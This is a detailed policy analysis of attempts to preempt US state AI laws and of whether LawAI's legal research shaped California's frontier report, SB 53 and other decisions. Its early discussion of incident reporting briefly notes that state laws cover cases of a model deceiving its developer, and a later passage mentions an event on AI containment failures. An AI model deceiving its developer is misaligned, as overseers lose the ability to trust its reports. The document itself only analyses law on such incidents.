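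A ceiling prevents those differences but makes every state depend on Congress to keep the federal rules up to date. Congress's record on frontier AI gives little reason to expect that it will. For now, a floor is the safer choice for disclosure and incident reporting, where complying with an additional state rule usually costs little. The case for a national rule is stronger for technical requirements that would force a company to train its model differently.

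Even a floor needs careful drafting, because it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than GAAIA's, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that GAAIA would count some incidents that the state laws leave out because no harm resulted. The state laws, in turn, cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer that GAAIA omits. If Congress preserved only "stricter" laws, a company could argue that New York's law didn't qualify. A better clause would require companies to obey both laws unless that was impossible.

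The incoming Democratic majorities improve the chances of a federal floor that states could exceed. But President Trump, who said in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", could veto such a bill.

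## Attempts to override state AI laws without Congress

President Trump had already tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A draft executive order leaked on November 19, 2025, and Trump signed a slightly milder version on December 11. An executive order can't displace a state law, so this one told federal officials to pressure states through lawsuits, grant money and the powers of two regulatory commissions. According to the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order had five main tools.

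| Tool | What officials had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department list | Identify "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Grant conditions | Deny some broadband money to states on the list, and consider doing the same with other grants | March 11 for broadband, none for other grants |
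| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal reporting standard that would override state ones | 90 days after the list appears |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |

The leaked draft had criticized both Colorado's discrimination law and California's SB 53, and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed order named only Colorado's law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought that omitting SB 53 made a federal challenge to it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain". Bullock also pointed out that the order's exemption for child safety laws applied only to the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress, so the task force could still sue over those laws.

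### The dormant commerce clause argument

The order directed the task force to look for state laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". This refers to the dormant commerce clause. In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the clause was a reason to strike down some state AI laws. AI companies sell to the whole country, so one state's rules impose costs everywhere. The firm argued that these costs would be excessive because proposals such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to deliver the large safety benefits claimed for them.

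The firm's argument depends on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in the state instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California, which would have required a new packing shed costing about $200,000. Arizona's only interest was in protecting the reputation of its growers. The Supreme Court struck down the order and said that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is invalid if its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

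The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The ban mostly affected farmers in other states, because Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none of it. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. This defeats most of the order's complaint that state AI laws reach beyond state borders.

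*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) was LawAI's reply, published the day after the draft order leaked. Bullock read *Ross* as generally limiting the dormant Commerce Clause to laws that deliberately favor a state's own businesses, which the main AI laws don't do. Even under *Pike*, Andreessen Horowitz would be asking a judge to decide that New York's legislature was wrong about safety. Judges usually leave such choices to legislators, and the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's order from safety laws, where courts have long accepted local regulation.

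Bullock's reading of *Ross* is a little too generous to the states. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test for laws that don't discriminate, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Barrett, still voted for California because she thought courts could not weigh the price of pork against the suffering of pigs. A judge might find it easier to weigh an AI company's costs against the deaths and damage a law prevents, since regulators routinely make such comparisons. Bullock called the argument "legally meritless" in November and "legally dubious" in December. The December description is more accurate.

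It would still probably fail against the frontier laws. Those laws impose their heaviest duties only on large developers, so the order's concern about start-ups hardly applies. Most of those developers already publish safety frameworks. SB 53 also burdens California's own companies most, rather than protecting them. Bullock acknowledged that a law exempting local developers from rules that outsiders had to follow would be much easier to attack.

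### xAI v. Weiser

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. Its first known case began as a lawsuit by xAI, which sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9 over SB 24-205. That law, the state's original AI discrimination law, was due to take effect on June 30.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four groups of claims by xAI: that the law compelled speech and favored some viewpoints, that it regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce, that it was too vague to follow, and that it denied people equal protection.

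The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Its complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits states' power to treat people differently by race, sex or religion. The department argued that Colorado was compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

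Suppose a company's hiring software recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female ones. The Colorado law defined discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact, even unintended ones. The department argued that a developer worried about liability would adjust the software to narrow the gap, and so treat applicants differently because of their sex. The law also exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, which supports the claim that Colorado was authorizing unequal treatment.

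The claim about compulsion is the weaker of the two. Colorado's law covered only differences in impact that were already "unlawful", and it required reasonable care rather than equal results. A developer could often comply by testing its software and removing questions unrelated to the job. Federal employment law has prohibited some unintentional discrimination for decades, and the Supreme Court has not held that this violates equal protection, though some justices have raised the possibility. The exemption for diversity efforts was more vulnerable because the Court has become much more hostile to racial preferences, but a judge could have struck it down and left the rest of the law in force.

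No judge ruled on these questions. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a pause that xAI and Weiser had requested together. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law or its replacement. The pause covers any violation up to 14 days after the court decides that request. The National Law Review said the pause prevents Weiser from enforcing the law.

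The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on Colorado to replace the law with SB 26-189 in May, but work on a replacement had begun before xAI sued. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) noted that Governor Jared Polis, who had long disliked the law, had released replacement language in March.

The case was still open in the autumn, but most of what the Justice Department had challenged was gone, and the department would have to rewrite its complaint to apply it to the new law. xAI has more left to challenge, because developers must still document their tools' intended uses, limitations and known risks for the businesses that use them, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* A challenge to that duty would mostly be about compelled disclosure.

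Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26, and enforcement was still suspended that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). If Colorado adopts final rules on January 1, 2027, the last day the law allows, xAI will have until January 29 to ask for its injunction. The new law could therefore be in effect for months before the state can punish anyone for breaking it.

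The Justice Department also supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, August 2026). Neither case concerns a frontier safety law.

### Whether Commerce published its list

AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* states that the Commerce Department published its list of onerous state AI laws on March 11, 2026, and that the list included Colorado's law and SB 53. This is very unlikely, because on March 6 the head of the department's broadband office said that guidance due on March 11 about states that might lose money over their AI laws would be late. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) quoted the office as saying it was "taking additional time to review the comments".

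On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) also reported that the department had neither finished nor announced the list, and WLF wrote in June that the department had "yet to publish" one. No list appears to have come out since. The wiki may have taken its date from the March 11 deadline.

The delay also affected the broadband condition, which applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90-day period, which begins when the list is published. The task force didn't have to wait, because the order lets it sue over any state AI law that conflicts with the president's policy.

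### Withholding broadband money

In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a $42.45 billion program to extend high-speed internet across the country. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. After NTIA cut the program's costs in 2025, about $21 billion remained that states had hoped to spend on things other than building networks. The order directed NTIA to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for that money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

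Congress can attach conditions to money it gives the states, but an agency needs authority from Congress to add its own. Under the Constitution's Spending Clause, the Supreme Court also requires conditions to be clear when a state accepts the money, related to the program's purpose, and not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it held that Congress couldn't threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money, often more than 10% of the state's budget, to make it expand the program.

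The coercion argument is probably the states' weakest. Divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, $21 billion is a one-time payment of $375 million each. That is a lot of money, but it is much closer to the amount at stake in the highway case than in the Medicaid case. The states have a better argument about authority, because Congress said nothing about AI when it created the program. To connect the two, the order asserted that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction. A duty to report AI safety incidents doesn't make it harder to lay cable, and Bullock found the order's argument hard to take seriously.

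Bullock also cited a precedent from November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law in return for transportation grants. The court held that the condition exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary and capricious, and violated the Spending Clause.

States would have a harder time in a broadband case, for reasons Bullock identified between November and December. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions about the program from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so states might not be able to argue that a condition was arbitrary. In suits under the broadband statute, courts can overturn NTIA's decisions only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that this limit doesn't cover claims that NTIA lacked authority or violated the Constitution.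 House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told NTIA in March that withholding money over AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment (a refusal to spend money Congress has appropriated).

NTIA has so far avoided a lawsuit by putting off a decision. In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised Congress guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The notice issued on September 3 instead covered a new round of bidding to connect homes that earlier rounds had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported an estimate that this could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses. NTIA said it would address those uses once it knew the cost. The steps in the notice could take up to 277 days, or until early June 2027.

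States were still waiting for the guidance on September 30, when six senators, including two Republicans, pressed the Commerce Department to release it, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law, but every state has had to wait, including those with no AI law that the White House dislikes.

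The threat was also poorly suited to deterring frontier regulation. Bullock quoted two conservative writers, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out in 2025 that small rural states need this money while California and New York can do without it. California, New York and Illinois are the states with frontier laws.

The order's instruction on other grants could eventually matter more, because the federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year and agencies have some choice over who gets more than a quarter of it. Bullock expected most of these grants to be safe, because Congress didn't create them to influence AI policy, but thought a few statutes might give an agency enough discretion. The order set no deadline for agencies to decide.

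### The FCC and the Communications Act

The FCC regulates telephone companies, broadcasters and other communications businesses under the Communications Act of 1934. It would need authority over AI companies to override state AI reporting laws. The act's two relevant categories are "telecommunications services", such as telephone lines, and "information services". Bullock wrote that AI systems fall into neither category under existing precedents.

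Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock called a "staunch supporter" of overriding state AI laws, studied the question in detail and also found it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. Because Spiwak wanted the FCC to have this power, his doubts are better evidence than those of opponents of preemption. Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge essentially agreed with Spiwak's conclusion.

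Classifying chatbots as information services probably wouldn't help the FCC override state AI laws. The FCC might argue that they qualify, since the act defines an information service broadly as a capability for generating or processing information over telecommunications. But the FCC has very little power to regulate information services. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), after the FCC repealed its own net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from adopting theirs, the D.C. Circuit held that it generally can't override state law in an area it has no authority to regulate. A new claim to authority over the AI industry would also have to survive *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine.

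The order required the FCC only to start considering a standard, and the deadline for that hasn't started because Commerce hasn't published its list. The FCC could still recommend a standard for Congress to adopt, which would avoid the problem of whether the FCC has the authority to adopt one itself.

### The FTC and "deception"

The order's most unusual theory is that a state law can force an AI company to deceive people. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under this theory, if a state makes a company change a model's "truthful outputs", the company can't obey both governments, so the federal ban displaces the state law. The main target was Colorado's original law, which the order said might make models "produce false results" to avoid differences between groups.

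Under the FTC's precedents, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The Colorado law never required developers to make false statements. The hiring software in the earlier example produces recommendations, and a recommendation to interview someone isn't true or false the way a test score is. Even if the developer changed how the software ranked people, it could disclose the change to employers. Nobody would then be deceived, and the developer could obey both laws. Bullock made a similar point about disclosure in December and thought the states would probably win.

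The FTC also lacks a good way to turn the theory into law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute but generally can't preempt state law. A company could cite the statement in court, but the judge would interpret the FTC Act independently. *Skidmore* deference wouldn't help the FTC much, because Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used the Act's ban on deception to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

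The FTC told Axios in April that its statement would "come out very soon", and it published a proposed version in July. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal mentioned Colorado's law, which the state had by then repealed. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. If it issues one, it will need a different example, because Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, mainly requires notices, explanations and human review, none of which changes a model's outputs.

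### LawAI's predictions a year later

Bullock's analysis of November 20, 2025, written a day after the leak, contained several forecasts that are now possible to check.

| Prediction in November 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The order wouldn't preempt any state law by itself | States passed more AI laws, including frontier laws | Right |
| The task force would have "slim pickings" | It joined one xAI suit, and the department backed another | Right so far |
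| Commerce clause challenges to the main AI laws would probably fail | xAI made the argument against Colorado, but the court hasn't ruled on it | Untested |
| The department probably wouldn't find a decisive new argument | It used equal protection, with no ruling on the merits | Right so far |
| Threats to funding had the most potential to affect state laws | NTIA hadn't announced an AI condition by the end of September | Not borne out so far |
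| The FCC has no authority to set a binding AI reporting standard | The FCC had no deadline to start | Untested |
| The FTC statement would target laws like Colorado's | The July proposal named Colorado's | Right |

This is a good record on fairly easy predictions. The order's text nearly settled the first and last, and Bullock declined to predict whether courts would let NTIA withhold the money or accept the FTC's theory. The forecasts about how courts would rule depended most on legal judgment, and they remain mostly untested because agencies missed their deadlines and Colorado replaced its law.

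The prediction about funding is the hardest to judge. Bullock expected the funding threat to work mainly on conservative states with small budgets, so new laws in New York and Illinois don't disprove it. A state legislator who dropped a bill to protect the broadband money might never have said so. The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. Axios reported that it had intervened in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. This kind of pressure doesn't depend on a legal theory, and courts are unlikely to review it.

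Bullock missed the equal protection argument, although the draft order already contained complaints about diversity policies. He also took the lack of company lawsuits as a sign that state laws weren't vulnerable to claims based on existing federal regulations. That inference has held up, because although xAI has since sued California, Colorado and Minnesota, all three suits rely on the Constitution. The Justice Department's known cases do not include the federal challenge to SB 53 that he considered probable in December 2025.

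## Which legal analyses policymakers used

A legal analysis can be right without affecting policy. On November 20, Bullock called the main legal theory in the leaked draft of the December 2025 order meritless, and three weeks later President Trump signed an order containing that theory. Whether policymakers use this research depends partly on what counts as use, though supporters and critics of the donors behind it both tend to assume that they do.

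### Four grades of use

| Grade | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | An official document names the work | The citation, and the point it supports |
| Consulted | Officials invited the author to testify, advise or brief them | An official record, or a dated account by the author |
| Adopted | The work's wording or reasoning appears in an official text | An earlier text that matches closely, and no common source |
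| Decisive | Officials made a different decision because of the work | Proof of what they would have done without it |

A citation is easy to check but may be weak evidence that officials used an analysis, because they also cite work for background or to reject it. An invitation shows that officials wanted to hear from someone, but they may not have taken the advice.

Adoption is harder to establish because lawmakers borrow from many places. The ACLU (2026) says AI bills often copy language from other bills or from model bills, which it finds by comparing texts. Its examples include model bills from Workday, a business software company, and from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. This method works only if the model bill is public. LawAI drafted model legislation in 2025, but its annual report doesn't identify any resulting bills.

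Almost nobody can prove that an analysis was decisive. If a senator drops a clause after staff read ten memos objecting to it, all ten authors can truthfully say that the senator did what they recommended. But the senator might have dropped it anyway, for example because of a poll. Only the senator knows, and senators have reasons to give a flattering explanation, just as groups that depend on donors have reasons to claim credit.

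### LawAI's comments on California's frontier report

California offers the best test of whether policymakers adopted legal researchers' suggestions, because the draft report, LawAI's comments and the final report are all available. The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 released the draft on March 18, 2025, and invited comments until April 8. On the last day, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) submitted *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* in their own names rather than the institute's. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17.

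| What LawAI's staff asked for | What the final report did |
|---|---|
| Explain that insurance works only alongside clear liability | Left the sentence on insurance unchanged |
| Treat the history of fossil fuels as a case for carbon pricing, not just outside risk assessment | Left the sentence unchanged |
| Avoid suggesting that whistleblowers need protection only when a company breaks its own policies | Kept the reference to company policies |
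| Mention California's existing whistleblower law | Left it out of the whistleblower section |
| Recommend a government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers | Kept a general call for a clear reporting process |
| Add four tests for choosing a threshold, such as how easily companies could evade it | Kept the original three |
| Warn against shielding AI companies from liability | Partly: clarified that its proposed "safe harbor" protects outside researchers, not AI companies |
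| Recommend combining compute thresholds with tests of capability | Partly: suggested compute as a first filter and called risk tests promising |
| Put more emphasis on updating thresholds | Did so |

Six of the nine requests failed, and the other three are weak evidence of influence. The working group received more than 60 submissions and promised not to attribute any of them. Bommasani and colleagues reported that many commenters wanted adaptable thresholds, but the draft had already acknowledged the need to update thresholds and suggested combining compute with other measures. The note about safe harbors is the most interesting overlap, but it only prevents a misunderstanding, whereas LawAI's staff had wanted a warning that protecting companies from lawsuits would give them less reason to be careful.

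The working group also moved away from LawAI on the use of compute. Weil and colleagues thought compute was the best available starting point for deciding which models to cover, while the final report strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone. Both texts call compute an "initial filter", but the working group cited four other works for that idea, including a paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

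In its annual report, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it had recommended substantive changes and was "satisfied with the content of the final report". Both may be true, but a donor who read both could easily conclude that the working group had accepted most of the changes.

None of the final report's 145 references is a LawAI publication, but the report does cite people close to the institute. Noam Kolt, a LawAI affiliate, was the lead author of a cited paper on what developers should report and to whom. Heim had co-written LawAI's paper on compute thresholds, but the working group cited only Heim's paper with Koessler. Two other writers in this field, Markus Anderljung and Peter Salib, reviewed the draft before its public release. No reviewer was listed as working for LawAI.

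For constitutional law, the working group relied on other organizations. Its final report added a passage on whether disclosure laws violate the First Amendment, citing the Congressional Research Service and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The passage cites CDT's guide to the subject when it advises lawmakers to require disclosure of facts rather than opinions. CDT's work therefore counts as cited and probably adopted. CDT (2025) had also sent comments on the draft, but the working group may have learned of the guide another way.

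### From the report to SB 53

The working group influenced SB 53 much more than LawAI's comments influenced the working group. The final report recommends that policymakers consider three things when choosing a threshold: how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider the same three things when it reviews the definition of a frontier model each year. Such a specific match, in a law passed three months after the report, is good evidence that legislators took the list from the report. Neither the report nor SB 53 includes LawAI's four additional tests.

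The act's incident reporting system also resembles the report's proposal. Bommasani and colleagues recommended requiring developers to report incidents while letting users do so voluntarily. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting channel that the public can also use. Senator Scott Wiener added the reporting duties to the bill in July 2025, a few weeks after the report came out.

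The report advised against thresholds based on general facts about a company, such as its size, because small companies can build influential models. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's staff had also preferred thresholds based on compute to those based on the developer, but they had recommended lighter duties for smaller companies, which the revenue test roughly provides. The test is also an obvious way to reduce opposition from small companies, so lawmakers could have chosen it without LawAI's advice.

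The act's whistleblower section is closer to LawAI's wording. Weil and colleagues suggested protecting employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". For catastrophic risks, SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Someone who compared only these two texts would probably conclude that California had copied LawAI.

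But LawAI's staff took the phrase from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act and pointed out that Illinois used similar language, so California's drafters could have found it in either place. SB 53 also protected AI employees before LawAI commented. Weil and colleagues cited the version then before the legislature, which covered disclosures about "critical risks", as an example for the working group to follow. So LawAI didn't originate the protection, and there is no good evidence that it supplied the final wording.

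### Advice in Brussels and Washington

LawAI's most prominent advisory work was in Europe. Its director, Christoph Winter, was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, so the chapter may affect how American companies manage risk even though no American legislature approved it.

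Winter's role counts as being consulted. The Institute for Law & AI doesn't identify any clause that Winter wrote or changed, and many companies, academics and civil society groups also took part in the drafting. The AI Office published several drafts, so researchers could look for Winter's influence in them if the legal advice were also public. Winter also told the European Parliament that it should strengthen the AI Office and require AI systems to follow the law, which counts as being consulted too.

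Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI was one of 12 specialists on a panel convened from January 13 to 15, 2025, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The panel discussed how federal agencies can protect privacy when they use AI, and identified 13 challenges. According to LawAI (2026), the GAO recommended in March 2026 that the White House budget office give agencies specific examples of privacy risks, and that it share more information or issue guidance on subjects such as auditing models that contain sensitive data.

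The panel as a whole probably influenced the recommendations. It had identified auditing such models as a challenge and discussed the conflict between protecting privacy and getting good performance, which the GAO also wanted the guidance to cover. But LawAI doesn't attribute any of these points to Arnold in its account, and the other 11 members included officials from the Commerce Department and the White House. Arnold was consulted, and no evidence supports a higher grade. The recommendations don't regulate AI developers, and the budget office can decline to follow them.

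LawAI was most closely involved in a major decision during the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2025 its researchers briefed congressional staff on Senate procedure, lawsuits and the risk to states' broadband money. The institute says it became a "go-to advisor". In one analysis, LawAI argued that the moratorium might violate the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with little connection to the budget out of certain budget bills. Senators removed the moratorium by a 99–1 vote, not through the Byrd Rule.

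LawAI has a stronger claim to have influenced the debate over the exemption for generally applicable laws. Shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn and the moratorium's sponsor agreed on a version with the "undue or disproportionate burden" test. LawAI's Arnold and Bullock published an analysis of that wording before the vote. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, saying the language didn't satisfy the people who most needed protection, and led the effort to remove the moratorium.

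This analysis may be the LawAI work most likely to have been decisive. The timing fits, and Blackburn's public reason was that the exemption protected too little. But governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups were making similar complaints. Without a statement from Blackburn or an aide about LawAI's analysis, the evidence supports a grade no higher than "consulted", and even that depends on LawAI's account of its briefings.

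LawAI's August 2026 event on AI containment failures doesn't qualify for any grade. Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote, but accepting the researchers' invitation didn't amount to asking for their advice. The GAAIA draft already included the mandatory incident reports that Arnold called for at the event.

### Trahan's change on state laws

Between June and November 2026, Trahan's position moved from GAAIA's ban on state laws about model development to the FRONTIER Act's narrower ban, and then to letting states keep stricter laws. Bullock had criticized GAAIA's ban, but that criticism may not explain the whole change.

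The FRONTIER Act, from July, is more likely to have drawn on Bullock's analysis, because it roughly follows the advice to preempt only narrow categories of state law. Trahan's office had also been open to fixing some of the other faults that Bullock found. The analysis may have shaped the bill, but any sponsor would have considered a narrower ban on state laws after House Democrats, safety advocates, industry groups and labor groups all objected to the June draft.

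The November proposal fits Bullock's advice less well because it gave the states more than Bullock had asked for. Bullock accepted that Congress should replace some state frontier laws with federal ones. Democrats won control of both chambers that month, which reduced Trahan's need to offer Republicans a federal ceiling. The election probably explains more of this change than any legal analysis.

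### Two executive orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and LawAI published its memorandum on existing legal powers the following July. The memorandum therefore can't have inspired the order's use of the Defense Production Act, or the reporting rule that the Commerce Department later proposed on Biden's instructions. The order influenced the memorandum, in which Bullock and colleagues analyzed it.

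Other research was published early enough to influence the executive order. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that the government needed more information about what developers were doing, and the order's reporting requirement provided some. But governments often require reports from industries that worry them, so the similarity doesn't prove that the officials who drafted the order used the paper. To confirm that, they would have to say what they had read.

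President Trump's December 2025 order offers stronger evidence that policymakers used a legal analysis, though it was one that LawAI rejected. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Bullock presumed that this referred to the argument that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published two months before the draft order leaked. The timing and subject support that reading, but several other commentators had made the same argument, and government lawyers know the doctrine. By the standard used to deny LawAI credit for SB 53's whistleblower wording, policymakers probably adopted the firm's analysis, but this isn't proven.

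Officials can use an analysis that turns out to be wrong. No court has accepted the commerce clause argument against a state AI law, and when the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, it relied on equal protection instead. Judges can also disregard legal advice. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in Anthropic's case, even though nearly all the outside briefs supported the company.

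| Case | Highest grade the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| California's report and SB 53 | Adopted |
| CDT's guide and California's report | Cited, probably adopted |
| Andreessen Horowitz and the December 2025 order | Probably adopted |
| Bullock and the FRONTIER Act's narrower ban | Possibly adopted |
| Winter and the EU code | Consulted |
| Arnold and the GAO panel | Consulted |
| LawAI and the moratorium | Consulted, by its own account |
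| LawAI's comments and California's report | None, though three changes overlap |
| LawAI and SB 53's whistleblower section | None |
| Bullock and Trahan's November proposal | None |
| LawAI's memorandum and Executive Order 14110 | None, because the order came first |

### Why officials used some analyses and not others

Whether a legal analysis agreed with what officials already wanted best explains whether they used it. The California working group emphasized updating thresholds after many commenters supported the idea, which was already in its draft. When LawAI wanted more attention to liability, the group did not change its sentences on insurance and fossil fuels. The White House used a theory that supported its campaign against state laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider overriding those laws, although Lawrence Spiwak had concluded that the attempt would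 probably fail. Spiwak wanted the commission to have that power, but the administration did not follow his analysis because its legal conclusion was unwelcome.

Policymakers don't always use a legal analysis, even when they share its goals. The working group and LawAI both wanted to protect whistleblowers, but the working group didn't mention California's existing whistleblower law, which would have taken one sentence. It acknowledged that commenters had asked for more on how new protections would relate to existing ones. It may just have run short of time or space.

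Access to policymakers also matters, and researchers have the most access when they write the official document themselves. Some members of the California working group had helped write a federal advisory committee's 2023 recommendation on reporting AI incidents, and Bommasani and colleagues based their section on incident reporting on it. The December order gave a role to David Sacks, a White House adviser and former venture capitalist who would have known the industry's arguments well. But the effect of access is hard to separate from that of agreement, because officials tend to invite people whose views they already find reasonable.

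Timing can rule out an analysis's influence, as it did for LawAI's memorandum and Biden's order. It may also have limited LawAI's influence in California, where its comments arrived after the working group had chosen a structure and sent the draft to reviewers. But a fast response isn't always enough. LawAI responded to the leaked preemption order within a day, and the White House still kept the commerce clause instruction.

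In California, Weil and colleagues, writing for LawAI, offered replacement text for five passages. Most of it was only a sentence or two, but the working group used none of it. Short memos may have helped more during the moratorium fight, when congressional staff had only days to understand a changing bill, but LawAI's account doesn't show which memos the staff used.

If officials mostly use legal research they already agree with, it will more often affect how they do something than whether they do it. In SB 53, for example, lawmakers had already decided to use a threshold, and the working group gave them a sensible list of things to check when revising it in the yearly review. This influence is modest but useful, since a badly chosen definition can exclude dangerous models from a law or include harmless ones.

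LawAI could make its influence much easier to judge by publishing the model legislation it drafts, with dates, and naming the bills it reviewed once they become public. Some legislators might object, since they often prefer to present a bill as their own work. Where legislators agreed, anyone could compare LawAI's draft with the bill and see which wording the bill kept.
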